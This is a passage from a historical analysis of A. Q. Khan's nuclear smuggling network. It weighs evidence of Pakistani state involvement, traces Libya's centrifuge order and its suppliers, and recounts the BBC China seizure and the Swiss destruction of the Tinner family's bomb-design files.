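Former CIA officer Lawler told the Indian news agency ANI in November 2025 that Khan "had certain Pakistani generals and leaders on his payroll", and stressed that the complicity of individuals did not amount to state policy (ETV Bharat, *Ex-CIA Officer Says Pakistani Generals Were On AQ Khan's Payroll*, 2025). As far as anyone knows, Lawler did not rely on Khan's word, and his claim has some authority because his team had infiltrated the network. But he named nobody, produced no documents, and was speaking more than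 twenty years after the events. He also described Khan paying generals, whereas Khan described North Korea paying one through him, though both could have happened.

Other accounts allege that officers knew about transfers or asked for them, but don't mention bribes. The Arms Control Association cites one that General Imtiaz Ali asked for equipment to be transferred to Iran between 1988 and 1990, and another that three successive army chiefs, Abdul Waheed, Jehangir Karamat and Musharraf, knew about aid to North Korea. At least some of these allegations came from Khan. Bhutto's testimony is more independent. She said that military officials and scientists approached her several times between 1988 and 1990 about exporting nuclear technology, and that she had set a policy against it in December 1988. She had political reasons to blame the army, which had hanged her father, but her story also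 explains why officers might have helped Khan without telling the prime minister.

Pakistan's military is widely thought to control the nuclear programme. Moving centrifuges out of one of the country's most sensitive sites and onto an aircraft would have involved guards, drivers and airfield officials. Some of them may have believed they were handling missile parts, or thought it unwise to ask, but it is harder to believe that no senior officer ever found out.

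### Were the transfers state policy?

The case that the transfers were state policy depends mainly on the claim that Pakistan bartered centrifuges for North Korean missiles. KRL acquired the missiles for the armed forces, and if the government knew that centrifuges were part of the exchange, it took part in the sale. Missiles and components from North Korea apparently travelled on government-owned C-130 transport planes. This shows official involvement in the missile purchase, which nobody seriously disputes, but no published manifest shows centrifuges on a return flight.

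Musharraf insisted that "whatever we bought from North Korea is with money". Some of his critics have suggested that Pakistan produce evidence that it paid cash, but it has not published any. Even complete receipts would not rule out the possibility that Khan added centrifuges on his own initiative to get a better deal or a private commission.

According to a New York Times report summarised by the Council on Foreign Relations, North Korea supplied missile parts to Pakistan perhaps as recently as July 2002. A Pakistani military spokesman dismissed the report. Khan had lost control of KRL by then, so someone else must have been running the missile trade. If the parts were still being exchanged for centrifuge technology, that would seriously undermine the theory that Khan acted alone, but the report does not establish that they were.

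Pakistan's export rules also attracted suspicion. In June 2000 the government published a notice on procedures for commercial nuclear exports that listed gas centrifuges among the goods, then withdrew it within days. The State Department reportedly thought that officials had copied the items from international control lists, which is more likely than the government publicly advertising a secret trade. The rules also exempted agencies under the defence ministry, so a weapons laboratory with military backing could have avoided the controls.

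American policy towards Pakistan is poor evidence of what happened. In March 2003 the State Department told Congress that the facts about possible nuclear transfers did not warrant sanctions, though it did penalise KRL for the missile trade. American officials wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, and proof of a barter could have triggered sanctions on its government, so they had strong reasons to accept that Khan had acted on his own.

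Christopher Clary, whose master's thesis the Federation of American Scientists has summarised, called the network "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever" and traced it to Pakistan's own purchasing operation. His account fits the evidence better than the view that Khan was a lone criminal or that he was carrying out a government plan. The state built the network, gave Khan great freedom to run it and ignored warnings. Some officers very probably knew about the North Korean transfers, and one or more may have approved them or taken money. There is no proof that the government as a whole decided to make the transfers. It is reasonable to suspect that it did so for North Korea, but less so for Iran and Libya, because neither had missiles to trade.

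### The fourth customer

Investigators also had to consider whether Khan had sold to anyone else. The IAEA traced almost all the centrifuge parts and materials from B. S. A. Tahir's operation, which supplied Libya, but some of its records did not match anything inspectors had recovered. Olli Heinonen, who led the investigation, told Pollack that the missing shipments might have been destroyed, dumped or kept somewhere. He added that members of the network used "the fourth customer" as a code, and that the agency never learned whom they meant.

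Khan's travels suggested Syria, Egypt, Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait as possible customers, and some lists included Turkey. Syria received the most scrutiny. Its president, Bashar al-Assad, claimed to have rejected a written offer from Khan in early 2001. In satellite photographs, a large building at Hasakah, in the north-east, resembled the blueprints for Libya's planned enrichment plant, but it turned out to be a cotton-spinning factory.

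Pollack proposed that another customer was India, the country Khan had built Pakistan's enrichment plant to counter. He noted that only Iran, North Korea and India were known to operate centrifuges similar to Pakistan's, and Iran and North Korea were already on the list of customers. India had advertised in newspapers for centrifuge parts, and the documents it gave bidders described something very close to the G-2, the model for the P-2.

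The Pakistani and Indian programmes also shared a supplier. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer in South Africa, sold equipment to KRL through Dubai. According to a South African court document, he had also supplied India's centrifuge programme since the late 1980s. Pollack thinks Khan knew this, because Khan gave his interrogators two contradictory explanations of how Pakistani technology might have reached India. One was that the foreign traders had served both countries without telling either. The other was that an Indian connection inside Farooq's Dubai business had exploited him. In his memoir, Musharraf repeats a version of the second explanation and calls it a "strong probability" that India's programme had roots in the Dubai network.

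As for motive, Pollack points out that India already had plutonium bombs, so Khan could have used the same excuse as he did for North Korea. Khan also habitually cheated his customers. India's design differs slightly from the P-2 in ways that seem to make it more likely to fail, and Pollack suggests that Khan may have been responsible for those differences.

The argument makes a leak to India plausible, but the inference that Khan was behind it is weak. Pakistan's P-2 was based on the German G-2, and Wisser worked with Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who had been at Leybold. They could have sold India drawings from Europe, or copies of Khan's, without asking him. Wisser tried to sell centrifuge designs to South Africa at around the same time. The differences between the Indian design and the P-2 might equally be mistakes or changes by Indian engineers. An interrogator in Islamabad would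 surely have asked Khan about India, so his having one or two answers ready does not show a guilty conscience.

India is also a poor match for the missing shipments. Its work on this type of centrifuge began before 1992, years before Tahir was making parts for Libya, and it was openly seeking bids for components in the years when the shipments disappeared. Pollack's list of possible customers excludes countries that, like Libya, bought centrifuge parts but never got them working. The fourth customer could have been such a country, or a buyer that backed out when the network collapsed. India may well have benefited from the network's designs, but if anyone ordered the missing goods, it was probably another customer.

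### Records that would settle the disputes

Khan died in 2021, and no foreign investigator ever questioned him directly. The best substitute is the transcript of his interrogation, which reportedly runs to hundreds of pages, but Pakistan has given other governments only a partial summary by the ISI. The full text would show what he said about particular generals before he had a public story to defend, and whether his questioners steered him away from discussing them.

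Financial and transport records would be more reliable than anything Khan said. Comparing Pakistan's payments for the No Dong missiles with the contracts would show whether it paid less than the agreed price. KRL's centrifuge inventory and the cargo manifests for flights to Pyongyang could show how many centrifuges left and who signed for them. To check the alleged bribes, investigators would need the original 1998 letter for forensic examination and the bank records of the people it names.

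Inspectors at Yongbyon could compare the older centrifuges with Pakistani parts and look for uranium particles like those they found in Iran. That could confirm the source of the technology, but not who in Pakistan approved the sale. Tahir's order books and shipping papers could help identify the fourth customer, as could India's early centrifuge drawings, which might still carry the marks of whoever copied them.

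## The centrifuge plant ordered by Libya, 1997–2003

Of Khan's known customers, only Libya tried to buy a complete enrichment plant. It had little of the industry needed to build one, so the network found workshops abroad to make the parts. Investigators know more about this order than about any other, because Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003 and let inspectors examine what it had bought.

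### From Khan's first offer to the full order

Khan approached Libya three years before his best-documented offer to Iran. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), he met a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and offered to sell centrifuge technology. The official thought Libya lacked the people and industry for it, and Libya declined.

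Libya already had a small centrifuge project. A foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but they did not produce a working machine. Talks with Khan resumed in late 1989 and led to a deal. In January 1991 Libya received P-1 drawings and some components but no complete centrifuge, and its officials felt they had overpaid. After the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, and Iran later received some of it.

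Libya left these contacts out of the history it gave inspectors in December 2003. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Libya revised its account only after members of the network had given the IAEA a different one. The purchases that followed the contacts are better documented.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Libya contacts the network again |
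| 1997 | It receives 20 complete P-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more |
| September 2000 | It receives two P-2 centrifuges and two small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride |
| After September 2000 | It orders 5,000 P-2 machines, then raises the order to 10,000, with all supporting equipment |
| February 2001 | It receives one large cylinder of uranium hexafluoride |
| Late 2001 | It acquires a precision workshop for making centrifuge parts |
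| Late 2001 or early 2002 | It receives documents on how to design and build a bomb |
| December 2002 | P-2 parts begin to arrive in large quantities |

Albright and Hinderstein add that one of the two sample P-2s was unfinished and could not be used with uranium gas. They date the large order to the late 1990s, but the IAEA's later date is more likely to be right, since the agency had seen payment and shipping records and a customer would normally want samples first.

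### What the plant could have produced

At the earlier figures of 2 SWU a year per machine and about 5,000 SWU per bomb, 10,000 centrifuges would produce 20,000 SWU a year, enough for four bombs. But the P-2 was a better machine. If each one produced 4 SWU a year, as North Korean officials claimed for their similar centrifuges, the total would be 40,000 SWU a year, enough for eight bombs.

Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), estimated that the plant could make enough HEU for roughly ten bombs a year. That would require either about 5 SWU per machine or slightly less HEU in each bomb. On any of these assumptions, Libya had ordered a bigger plant than the one Western agencies believed Pakistan had before 1992.

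It is much less clear what Libya would have fed into the plant. Making eight bombs a year would take about 45 tonnes of natural uranium annually. The network had discussed supplying 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 13.5 tonnes of uranium, enough for less than four months. It delivered only about 2 tonnes of the hexafluoride, enough for less than two weeks.

Malaysian police described the gas as enriched, which would have made it far more useful to a bomb programme. The IAEA tested all three cylinders and found natural uranium in two and depleted uranium in the third. It reported the last result, for the large cylinder, in August 2004 in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004), a follow-up to earlier reports with the same title. Four years later, the IAEA still did not know where the gas had come from.

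Between 1978 and 1981 Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger, enough to supply the centrifuge plant for about 35 years, but it could not turn the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride gas. It had ordered a modular conversion plant in 1984. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (May 2004), the conversion plant arrived without instructions for assembly or operation, and the equipment for making uranium hexafluoride never came. In 1995 Libyan scientists asked their government for equipment to make 15 to 30 tonnes of the gas a year. They did not get it, and even 30 tonnes a year would have met less than half the centrifuge plant's needs.

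In 2003 Libya was spending heavily on centrifuges but had almost no gas to put in them. The network had also promised Libya the means to make the gas, so it might eventually have had enough.

### Suppliers in thirteen countries

The IAEA found that companies and workshops in thirteen countries had made or shipped goods for the P-2 order. The main ones named so far are below.

| Place | People or firms | Contribution |
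|---|---|---|
| Dubai | B. S. A. Tahir, SMB Group | Orders, payments and forwarding |
| Malaysia | Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) | Non-rotating metal parts |
| Singapore | Bikar Metal, a German subsidiary | Semi-finished metal for SCOPE |
| Turkey | Workshops linked to Gunas Jireh and Selim Alguadis | Motors, power supplies and electrical cabinets |
| South Africa | Tradefin Engineering, Krisch Engineering | Piping and equipment to move gas in and out of the centrifuges |
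| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco; Gotthard Lerch | Valves, machine tools and technical supervision |
| Spain and Italy | Equipment manufacturers | Machines for Libya's own workshop |

Much of the evidence about individuals comes from Tahir, whom Malaysian police questioned after the network was exposed. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published the results that February. Tahir had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. The police also had reason to be lenient with SCOPE, the company they were investigating, because Kamaluddin Abdullah, the prime minister's son, partly owned it. The opposition politician Lim Kit Siang pointed out that the police had called the allegation against SCOPE baseless two weeks before they published the results.

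#### Dubai

Tahir took over his family's trading business in 1985 and met Khan while selling air conditioners to KRL. By 2003 the business sold computers. In a speech, President George W. Bush called it a front for the network and Tahir the network's "chief financial officer and money launderer".

The workshops sent finished parts to Dubai with certificates that named a false end user. Tahir's people then repackaged the parts for Libya. This kept Libya's name off the manufacturers' paperwork, and no manufacturer needed to see the whole order.

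Tahir could not plausibly claim ignorance, because by his own account he had sat in on Khan's meetings with Libyan officials in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai. His actions in Dubai may not have broken local law, since the United Arab Emirates had no general export-control law until 2007. But a false certificate could still break the law of the country that had exported the goods.

#### Malaysia

SCOPE had a small factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, with about 30 permanent staff. Tahir had first planned to make the parts in Turkey with Jireh, but in 2001 he offered SCOPE the work, worth about 13 million ringgit, as an order for the oil and gas industry. SCOPE made 14 types of component and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. A P-2 has roughly a hundred different parts, so this fits Albright and Hinderstein's estimate that the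 factory supplied 15 percent of the components destined for Libya.

Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, joined the factory as a consultant in April 2002 on Tahir's recommendation and set up the machines. Staff noticed that whenever they finished a component, he took back the drawings and erased the copies on the company's computer. He told them he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him. In October 2003, the month of the seizure, he left with the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

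SCOPE's managers admitted making the parts but denied knowing what they were for, and the police accepted this. Their denial is plausible, because specialists at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board saw police photographs of the parts and could not tell that they belonged to a centrifuge either. The specialists wrote that the parts could fit "many industrial or home components". Still, the managers might have asked why an oil and gas customer needed so much secrecy.

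The police also concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. This was sound as to Malaysian law, since the country's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover the parts. They were wrong to say that the NPT has no control over centrifuge components, because Article III covers specially designed equipment. But the treaty binds governments, not companies, and Malaysia, though a member, had passed no law that would have applied it to SCOPE.

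They also pointed out that most of the middlemen were Europeans, whose governments belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and that SCOPE had bought its metal from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore. The police said the metal was not a controlled item, so this supplier probably needed no licence either.

#### Turkey

Turkish workshops assembled centrifuge motors and power supplies, partly from components imported from Europe. Tahir told the police that Jireh, a former Siemens employee, had supplied castings and a dynamo for Libya's workshop at Khan's request. He also said that Alguadis, an engineer who had reportedly known Khan since the 1980s, had supplied electrical cabinets and voltage regulators.

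If Tahir was right about Khan's request, Jireh at least knew whom he was dealing with. That does not prove that either man knew the goods were for enrichment, and the police report contains only Tahir's account. Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so its exporters needed licences for listed equipment, but an ordinary electrical cabinet might not have been on any list. British officials had faced the same problem with Emerson's inverters.

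#### South Africa

Tradefin Engineering in Vanderbijlpark, south of Johannesburg, built the system that would have fed gas into the centrifuges and collected the enriched uranium. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that it was designed for 1,000 centrifuges. Libya told inspectors that its engineers had studied supporting equipment for all 10,000 centrifuges in "another African country". This was almost certainly the same equipment. The figures are hard to reconcile unless the newspaper was describing one section of a larger system.

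The South Africans knew much more than SCOPE's staff did. Tradefin's owner, Johan Meyer, had worked in South Africa's own enrichment programme in the 1980s. He admitted in a sworn statement that the equipment was for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said Meyer did not know it was going to Libya. Gerhard Wisser, who ran Krisch Engineering, had reportedly supplied the apartheid government's weapons programme, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA nuclear ring's international links* (2004).

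After Libya's announcement, Wisser and Meyer exchanged text messages, which Arms Control Wonk quotes: "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all" and "They fed us to the dogs." The Mail & Guardian (2006) identified the "bird" as the equipment built and stored at Tradefin. People who thought they had made ordinary industrial piping would have had no reason to destroy it.

South African prosecutors charged Meyer under the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act and the Nuclear Energy Act, according to the Taipei Times (2004). Abdul Minty, the official in charge of non-proliferation controls, told the IAEA that the case concerned enrichment components made without authorisation and the import and export of a controlled machine tool. Meyer became a prosecution witness, and Wisser pleaded guilty in 2007. Reddiar writes in an article on South Africa's controls that the network's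 infiltration of local industry nonetheless exposed deficiencies in the law.

#### Switzerland, Germany and Britain

The European engineers had been in this trade the longest. Tahir said Friedrich Tinner had dealt with Khan since the 1980s and had arranged for several European companies to make valves and other parts. Marco Tinner's company imported some of SCOPE's machine tools. Lerch's former employer, Leybold, had supplied several secret nuclear programmes. Tahir alleged that Lerch had tried and failed to obtain pipes from South Africa for Libya's workshop, although Libya had already paid.

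Tahir also said that Peter Griffin, a British businessman living in France, had planned the workshop, which the network called Machine Shop 1001. He alleged that Griffin had drawn up its layout, supplied a lathe and an Italian furnace, and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to use the lathe. The police said they had found a note, apparently signed by Griffin, recommending a machine that SCOPE later bought. The note would connect him to planning the factory, but it does not show that he knew what the machine would make.

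The police believed that some suppliers, mostly Europeans who had worked with Khan since the 1980s, knew what the goods were for. Urs Tinner's behaviour at SCOPE suggests that he knew too. The legal position varied with the goods. Albright and Hinderstein note that much of the workshop's equipment was adequate for making centrifuges but not necessarily on a control list. An exporter might break the law if he knew that such a machine was for a weapons programme, yet need no licence if he did not, so prosecutors had to prove what each man knew.

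### The seizure of the BBC China

The CIA had penetrated the network by 2000, and by early 2003 the American and British governments had decided to act. They chose to intercept a shipment from Malaysia that Tahir had sent on from Dubai aboard the German-owned ship BBC China. German and Italian authorities helped divert the ship to Taranto, Italy, where officials removed five containers on 4 October 2003. The ship's manifest listed them as "used machine parts".

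The seized containers held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The boxes contained casings for 2,208 centrifuges, more than a fifth of Libya's order, along with thousands of other parts. Supporters of the Proliferation Security Initiative later claimed the seizure as its first success.

The search missed other goods. Tahir told the police that the same ship was carrying Jireh's consignment for Libya's workshop, which went through untouched. He also said he had sent Alguadis's electrical equipment to Libya through Dubai two weeks after the seizure. The Malaysian police found this suspicious and suggested that the operation deserved scepticism, but the authorities may have known about only part of the cargo. In March 2004 another container of P-2 parts, which had escaped notice on the BBC China, reached Libya, and Libya reported it to the IAEA.

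On 10 November 2003, CIA and MI6 officers visited the head of Malaysia's Special Branch and asked for help. Malaysia began its investigation only then, five weeks after the seizure. Urs Tinner had already left with his hard disk.

### Renunciation and inspections

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. Ten days later it gave the IAEA a four-page history of its undeclared work and agreed to let inspectors visit more places than its existing safeguards agreement required. In January, inspectors found the P-2 parts in Libya's stores, still in their boxes.

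By early March the United States had removed the centrifuges, the components and the conversion plant. The IAEA's board ruled that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement and reported this to the Security Council for information only. It also praised Libya for its cooperation. Inspectors looked for work on a bomb at more than two dozen laboratories, factories and military sites, and found none.

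Some of the equipment carried particles of enriched uranium, which still had to be explained. Libya, like Iran, blamed its foreign supplier. Pakistan sent centrifuge components to the IAEA in May 2005, and the agency tested them and found Libya's explanation consistent with the results.

In its final judgement in 2008, the IAEA called Libya's account of the P-2 order "consistent" with its findings, because it could check the account against interviews, samples, and payment and shipping records. It said only that Libya's statements about the deals before 1995 were "not inconsistent", because it had found no contradiction but had too few records to confirm them. The earlier account is therefore much less certain, and Libya had previously omitted part of it.

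### Why Libya gave up

Bush administration officials credited the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 with persuading Libya to give up its nuclear weapons program. The invasion showed what might happen to a hostile government suspected of seeking such weapons. The timing gives this explanation some support, since Libyan envoys approached British intelligence days before the invasion began.

Others credit sanctions and years of diplomacy. Libya had been isolated since the 1980s. SIPRI's *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological* lists Libya's links to the attacks on the Rome and Vienna airports in 1985 and the Berlin nightclub bombing in 1986. The UN imposed an embargo after the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and lifted it in September 2003 once Libya had agreed to compensate the victims' families, but American sanctions remained. Martin Indyk, a senior State Department official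 under President Clinton, later said that Libya had offered to give up its weapons programmes in secret talks in 1999. If so, it was looking for a deal well before the Iraq war. But it ordered thousands of centrifuges in 2000 or later, so it can hardly have made a firm decision to disarm when it made the offer.

The seizure of the BBC China suggests another explanation. Centrifuge parts kept arriving while Libya was negotiating with Britain and the United States, and SCOPE's last shipment left Malaysia five months after the talks began. Libya may have been keeping the programme as a bargaining chip, or hoping to trade away its chemical weapons and keep the centrifuges. It may also have let existing orders continue until it had a firm agreement. After the October seizure, Libya could no longer expect to hide its purchases, and it renounced the programme within eleven weeks.

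These explanations are more compatible than the political argument over them suggests. The wish to end sanctions probably brought Libya to the talks, with the war in Iraq adding some urgency, and the seizure ruled out a partial deal. Libya also had much less to give up than a country with a working plant, because it had paid the network for years without enriching any uranium.

### The bomb design on paper

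Libya also handed over documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. According to Albright and Hinderstein, inspectors reportedly received them in two white plastic shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. The documents went to the United States under IAEA seal in January 2004.

The design was a Chinese one from the 1960s. The papers included dated notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts, whom the note-takers named. Pakistan seems to have received the information in the early 1980s, when China was helping its weapons programme. The note-takers apparently worked for A.Q. Khan, since they disparaged the rival programme run by Munir Khan, chairman of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. The network passed the papers to Libya in late 2001 or early 2002.

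These clues make the Chinese origin very likely, but they are weaker evidence of who approved the transfer to Libya. Albright and Hinderstein found no direct evidence in the documents that they had come from Pakistan, and the shopping bag is only weak evidence of it. The IAEA later drew on interviews with members of the network and information from Pakistani authorities, and said it had established the likely origin and route of most of the material, but it did not name the countries.

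Libya said it had never acted on the documents or even checked whether they were credible. The IAEA found this "surprising" for a country putting so much effort into enrichment. Libya's inaction seems less strange if its officials expected to wait years for HEU, but they could also have studied the papers without leaving a trace. The inspectors concluded that Libya lacked the ability to make the components in any case. The documents were also incomplete, so Libya would have had to ask its suppliers for more or do its own development work.

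Libya said it had received no bomb information in electronic form. Other members of the network did have such files, which were much easier to copy than two bags of paper.

### Why the plant never ran

The most immediate reason is that Libya never received the rotating parts, which are the hardest to make. SCOPE could make only stationary ones. Tradefin had tried to make P-2 rotors and failed, even though Meyer had worked in an enrichment programme. Albright and Hinderstein suggest that if the network could not find another manufacturer, Libya might have had to make the missing parts in its own workshop. Its newly trained technicians would then have had to make parts that Tradefin, an experienced South African engineering company, could not.

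Libya had 20 complete centrifuges of the simpler P-1 design, rotors included, from 1997, but by its own account it did not successfully test one until October 2000. It then began to build cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. It had finished none of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. Libya said it never put uranium gas into any of them, and the IAEA found no reason to doubt this.

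Libya had compact disks with full sets of drawings for the P-1 and similar data for the P-2, as well as manuals for assembling and testing the P-1. It had also sent people to several continents for training in subjects such as welding, gas handling, power systems and quality control. However, Libya told the IAEA that its staff had received no practical training in assembling or operating centrifuges.

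Pakistan could draw on Khan's experience at FDO, while Iran's engineers questioned the network and eventually learned to make most components themselves. Libya ordered finished parts to try to avoid learning to make them, so its staff had fewer chances to discover why a machine failed.

Before Khan's involvement, a foreign expert with relevant experience worked alongside Libyan technicians for about a decade, but they did not produce a working centrifuge. Expert help was evidently not enough in a country with so little industry and so few trained people. The government also repeatedly reorganised the agencies running the nuclear programme between 1986 and 2003, which supports Kemp's view that Libya's own politics and bureaucracy held the programme back.

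The conversion plant ran into similar trouble, though it involved no secret centrifuge technology. Libya ordered it in 1984, stored the modules at various sites for years, and did not assemble most of them until 1998. It began testing the plant, without uranium, only in early 2002, then dismantled and moved it.

Libya's failure is weaker evidence about the P-2 plant, because the programme ended only a year after the parts began to arrive in quantity. The network had also promised continuing help with assembly and operation, which might have supplied the missing skills. In 2005 Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya could have assembled the plant in about four or five years if nobody had stopped it, roughly thirteen years after it revived the programme in 1995. Union Carbide's analysts had allowed about nine years for a country that had little industry but could use foreign advisers and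 imported equipment. Even thirteen years may be optimistic, since Albright and Hinderstein assumed that the network could find someone to make the rotors and that Libya's engineers, who had not yet completed a cascade of nine machines, could learn to run thousands.

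## The bomb designs on the Tinner family's computers

Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, the Swiss engineers who had helped equip the Libyan plant, had electronic bomb designs on their computers, whereas Libya's design was on paper. Swiss investigators seized the files in 2004. Three years later the Swiss cabinet ordered officials to destroy them along with the rest of the seized evidence, which led to a dispute with parliament and the courts.

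### The electronic designs

Albright described the files in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (2008), a report for the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) in Washington. The files held more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted information, which investigators struggled to decipher, and included designs for nuclear weapons smaller and more sophisticated than the one in the design Libya had bought. Albright thought these designs would have been ideal for Iran and North Korea, which were both struggling to build a warhead small enough for their missiles.

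HeraldNet's *Smugglers had design for advanced warhead, report says* reports that his information came from IAEA investigators and suggested that the design resembled a Pakistani weapon. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that a second design existed.

Swiss authorities have since confirmed that the Tinners had bomb designs. Much of the detail comes from the control delegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. Its account of 2009 appears in the *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010) of the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen und Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der eidgenössischen Räte. Copies that escaped destruction included 103 pages of bomb designs, or 58 without duplicates. An IAEA expert who examined the pages said they did not contain all the knowledge needed to build a weapon. The pages came from only part of the evidence, so the original files may have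 contained more. The claims about how advanced the designs were, and that they were Pakistani, still depend mainly on Albright's informants.

### Other copies and Khan's denial

Albright quoted a senior IAEA official who thought others besides the Tinners were bound to have received the designs. Crail wrote in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that the compact design had reportedly turned up on computers linked to the network in Bangkok and "several other cities around the world". Albright's report mentions no other cities, and Crail did not say who had found the copies.

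Even if those reports were wrong, other copies probably existed. Albright asked why the Tinners would have had the designs unless they had sold them for Khan or intended to. They might instead have been keeping a backup for him, but a backup would also imply another copy. It is uncertain whether Iran or North Korea ever received the compact design.

In June 2008 Khan told the newspaper NZZ am Sonntag that neither he nor Pakistan "had anything to do with what Tinner or his sons had on their computers", according to Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans*. Pakistan's foreign ministry said that no foreigner had access to the country's nuclear designs.

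There are two reasons to doubt these denials. Albright reported that when an IAEA official privately told Pakistani officials about the files, they were shocked because they realised the designs had to be theirs. The control delegation also concluded that the designs had reached the Tinners through Khan's network. That doesn't prove Khan sent them himself, since one of his partners could have copied them without asking.

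### The CIA search and the American requests

The CIA may have copied the files before the Swiss seized them. On 21 June 2003, six of its agents went to see what Marco Tinner had, but accounts of the visit differ. Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *Christoph Blochers Geheimmission in Amerika* (2019), relying on a book by Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz, describes a secret night-time break-in at his house in Jenins, in eastern Switzerland. One agent kept watch while the others spent two hours copying everything on Tinner's computers, and a separate team kept him busy at a hotel in Liechtenstein. Swissinfo's *Swiss man secretly helped CIA in nuclear sting* summarises the parliamentary report's account, in which the six agents approached Tinner with what they said was a search warrant and persuaded him to cooperate.

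If the newspaper is right, the CIA had the bomb designs about three years before American officials asked Switzerland for them. Its analysts may not have realised they had them, because the files were hard to decipher and the Tinners apparently never mentioned the designs.

The Swiss government had no nuclear weapons experts, so in 2006 it asked the IAEA to look at the seized files. The agency advised the Swiss to contact the United States or the five recognised nuclear powers as a group. On 12 July 2006 the American attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, told the Swiss justice minister, Christoph Blocher, that the evidence included bomb designs. According to Neue Zürcher Zeitung, Gonzales asked Switzerland to drop the case against the Tinners and hand over all the files.

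Blocher did not want to give Swiss evidence to another country. He proposed destroying the evidence in Switzerland under IAEA supervision, which would remove the dangerous papers and probably end the prosecution without an explicit order. In July 2007 he returned to Washington and reached an understanding with Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, subject to cabinet approval. Switzerland would not prosecute the CIA agents who had entered Marco's house, and the Americans would accept destruction instead of a handover.

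The cabinet approved both parts. On 29 August 2007 it refused to let prosecutors pursue either the American agents or the Tinners for illegal intelligence work. On 14 November it used emergency powers to order the destruction of everything investigators had seized from the family, including all copies. Blocher asked the federal chancellor, who normally attended cabinet meetings, to leave the room before the seven ministers voted.

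### The destruction and Couchepin's statement

Over three days in late February 2008, officials took 1.9 tonnes of evidence to a waste incinerator in Bern. According to Neue Zürcher Zeitung, the evidence included shredded papers and smashed computers, hard disks, tubes and valves, and the CIA's station chief in Geneva watched over the burning. Several news reports wrongly date the destruction to 2007, the year it was ordered.

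The control delegation had learned of the order only that month, after questioning the justice ministry. It recommended destroying only the papers that raised problems under international law and keeping the rest for the examining magistrate, the judge who would decide whether to recommend charges. It did not know that the ministry was about to burn everything, and its advice came too late.

On 23 May 2008 Swiss president Pascal Couchepin publicly confirmed the destruction of the papers, which he said included bomb designs, centrifuge blueprints and plans for missile delivery systems. According to Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*, he argued that the NPT did not allow Switzerland to keep them, given the risk that they could reach "a terrorist organisation or a non-authorised state". He also disclosed that the cabinet had stopped the inquiry into the Tinners' work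 for a foreign government, which strengthened suspicions that the cabinet was protecting the CIA.

A diplomat familiar with the case was unconvinced by the security argument. He told Crail that if the Swiss could safeguard billions in numbered bank accounts, "they can guard a few CDs".

### The forgotten folders

On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the case found 39 folders of evidence in his office's archive. In spring 2006, while copying their final report and its attachments, the federal police had asked whether the prosecutors wanted a set. Administrative staff accepted to save themselves copying the papers later. They put the folders in the archive for lack of space and apparently forgot about them.

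The team in charge of the destruction had never established where all the copies were. It also missed papers that the Federal Criminal Court and the Federal Supreme Court had received during earlier appeals. In April 2009 the Federal Criminal Court wrote to Justice Minister Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf to ask whether its papers needed special protection. The ministry later said the letter had never arrived.

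The ministry learned of the folders at once but did not tell the control delegation until 28 January 2009. By then the delegation had published *Fall Tinner* (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der Eidgenössischen Räte, 2009), its report on the original destruction. The dispute then resumed over the copies.

| Date in 2009 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The cabinet decides that the IAEA should pick out the most sensitive papers and take charge of them |
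| 18–20 March | An IAEA expert marks the bomb designs and the enrichment papers |
| 1 April | The cabinet announces the find; the examining magistrate, Andreas Müller, learns of it at the same time as the public |
| 7 May | Müller receives 24 of the 39 folders |
| 10 June | The IAEA declines to take the papers |
| 24 June | The cabinet orders the destruction of the bomb designs; the Federal Criminal Court insists that it keep them until the case ends |
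| 8 July | The court authorises Müller to take the papers by force if necessary |
| 9 July | Müller and Bern cantonal police search federal police offices |
| 27 July | The cabinet postpones the destruction |

The search did not produce the papers. According to Neue Zürcher Zeitung, armed federal police faced the cantonal officers while both sides argued over a safe that held the key to the storeroom. The most senior federal officer present sat on the safe. After hours of negotiation, the two sides agreed to seal it and store it at a bank. DW's *Swiss intrigue* (2009) quotes the government's position that nobody could appeal against such a cabinet decision and that the magistrate's order had no effect.

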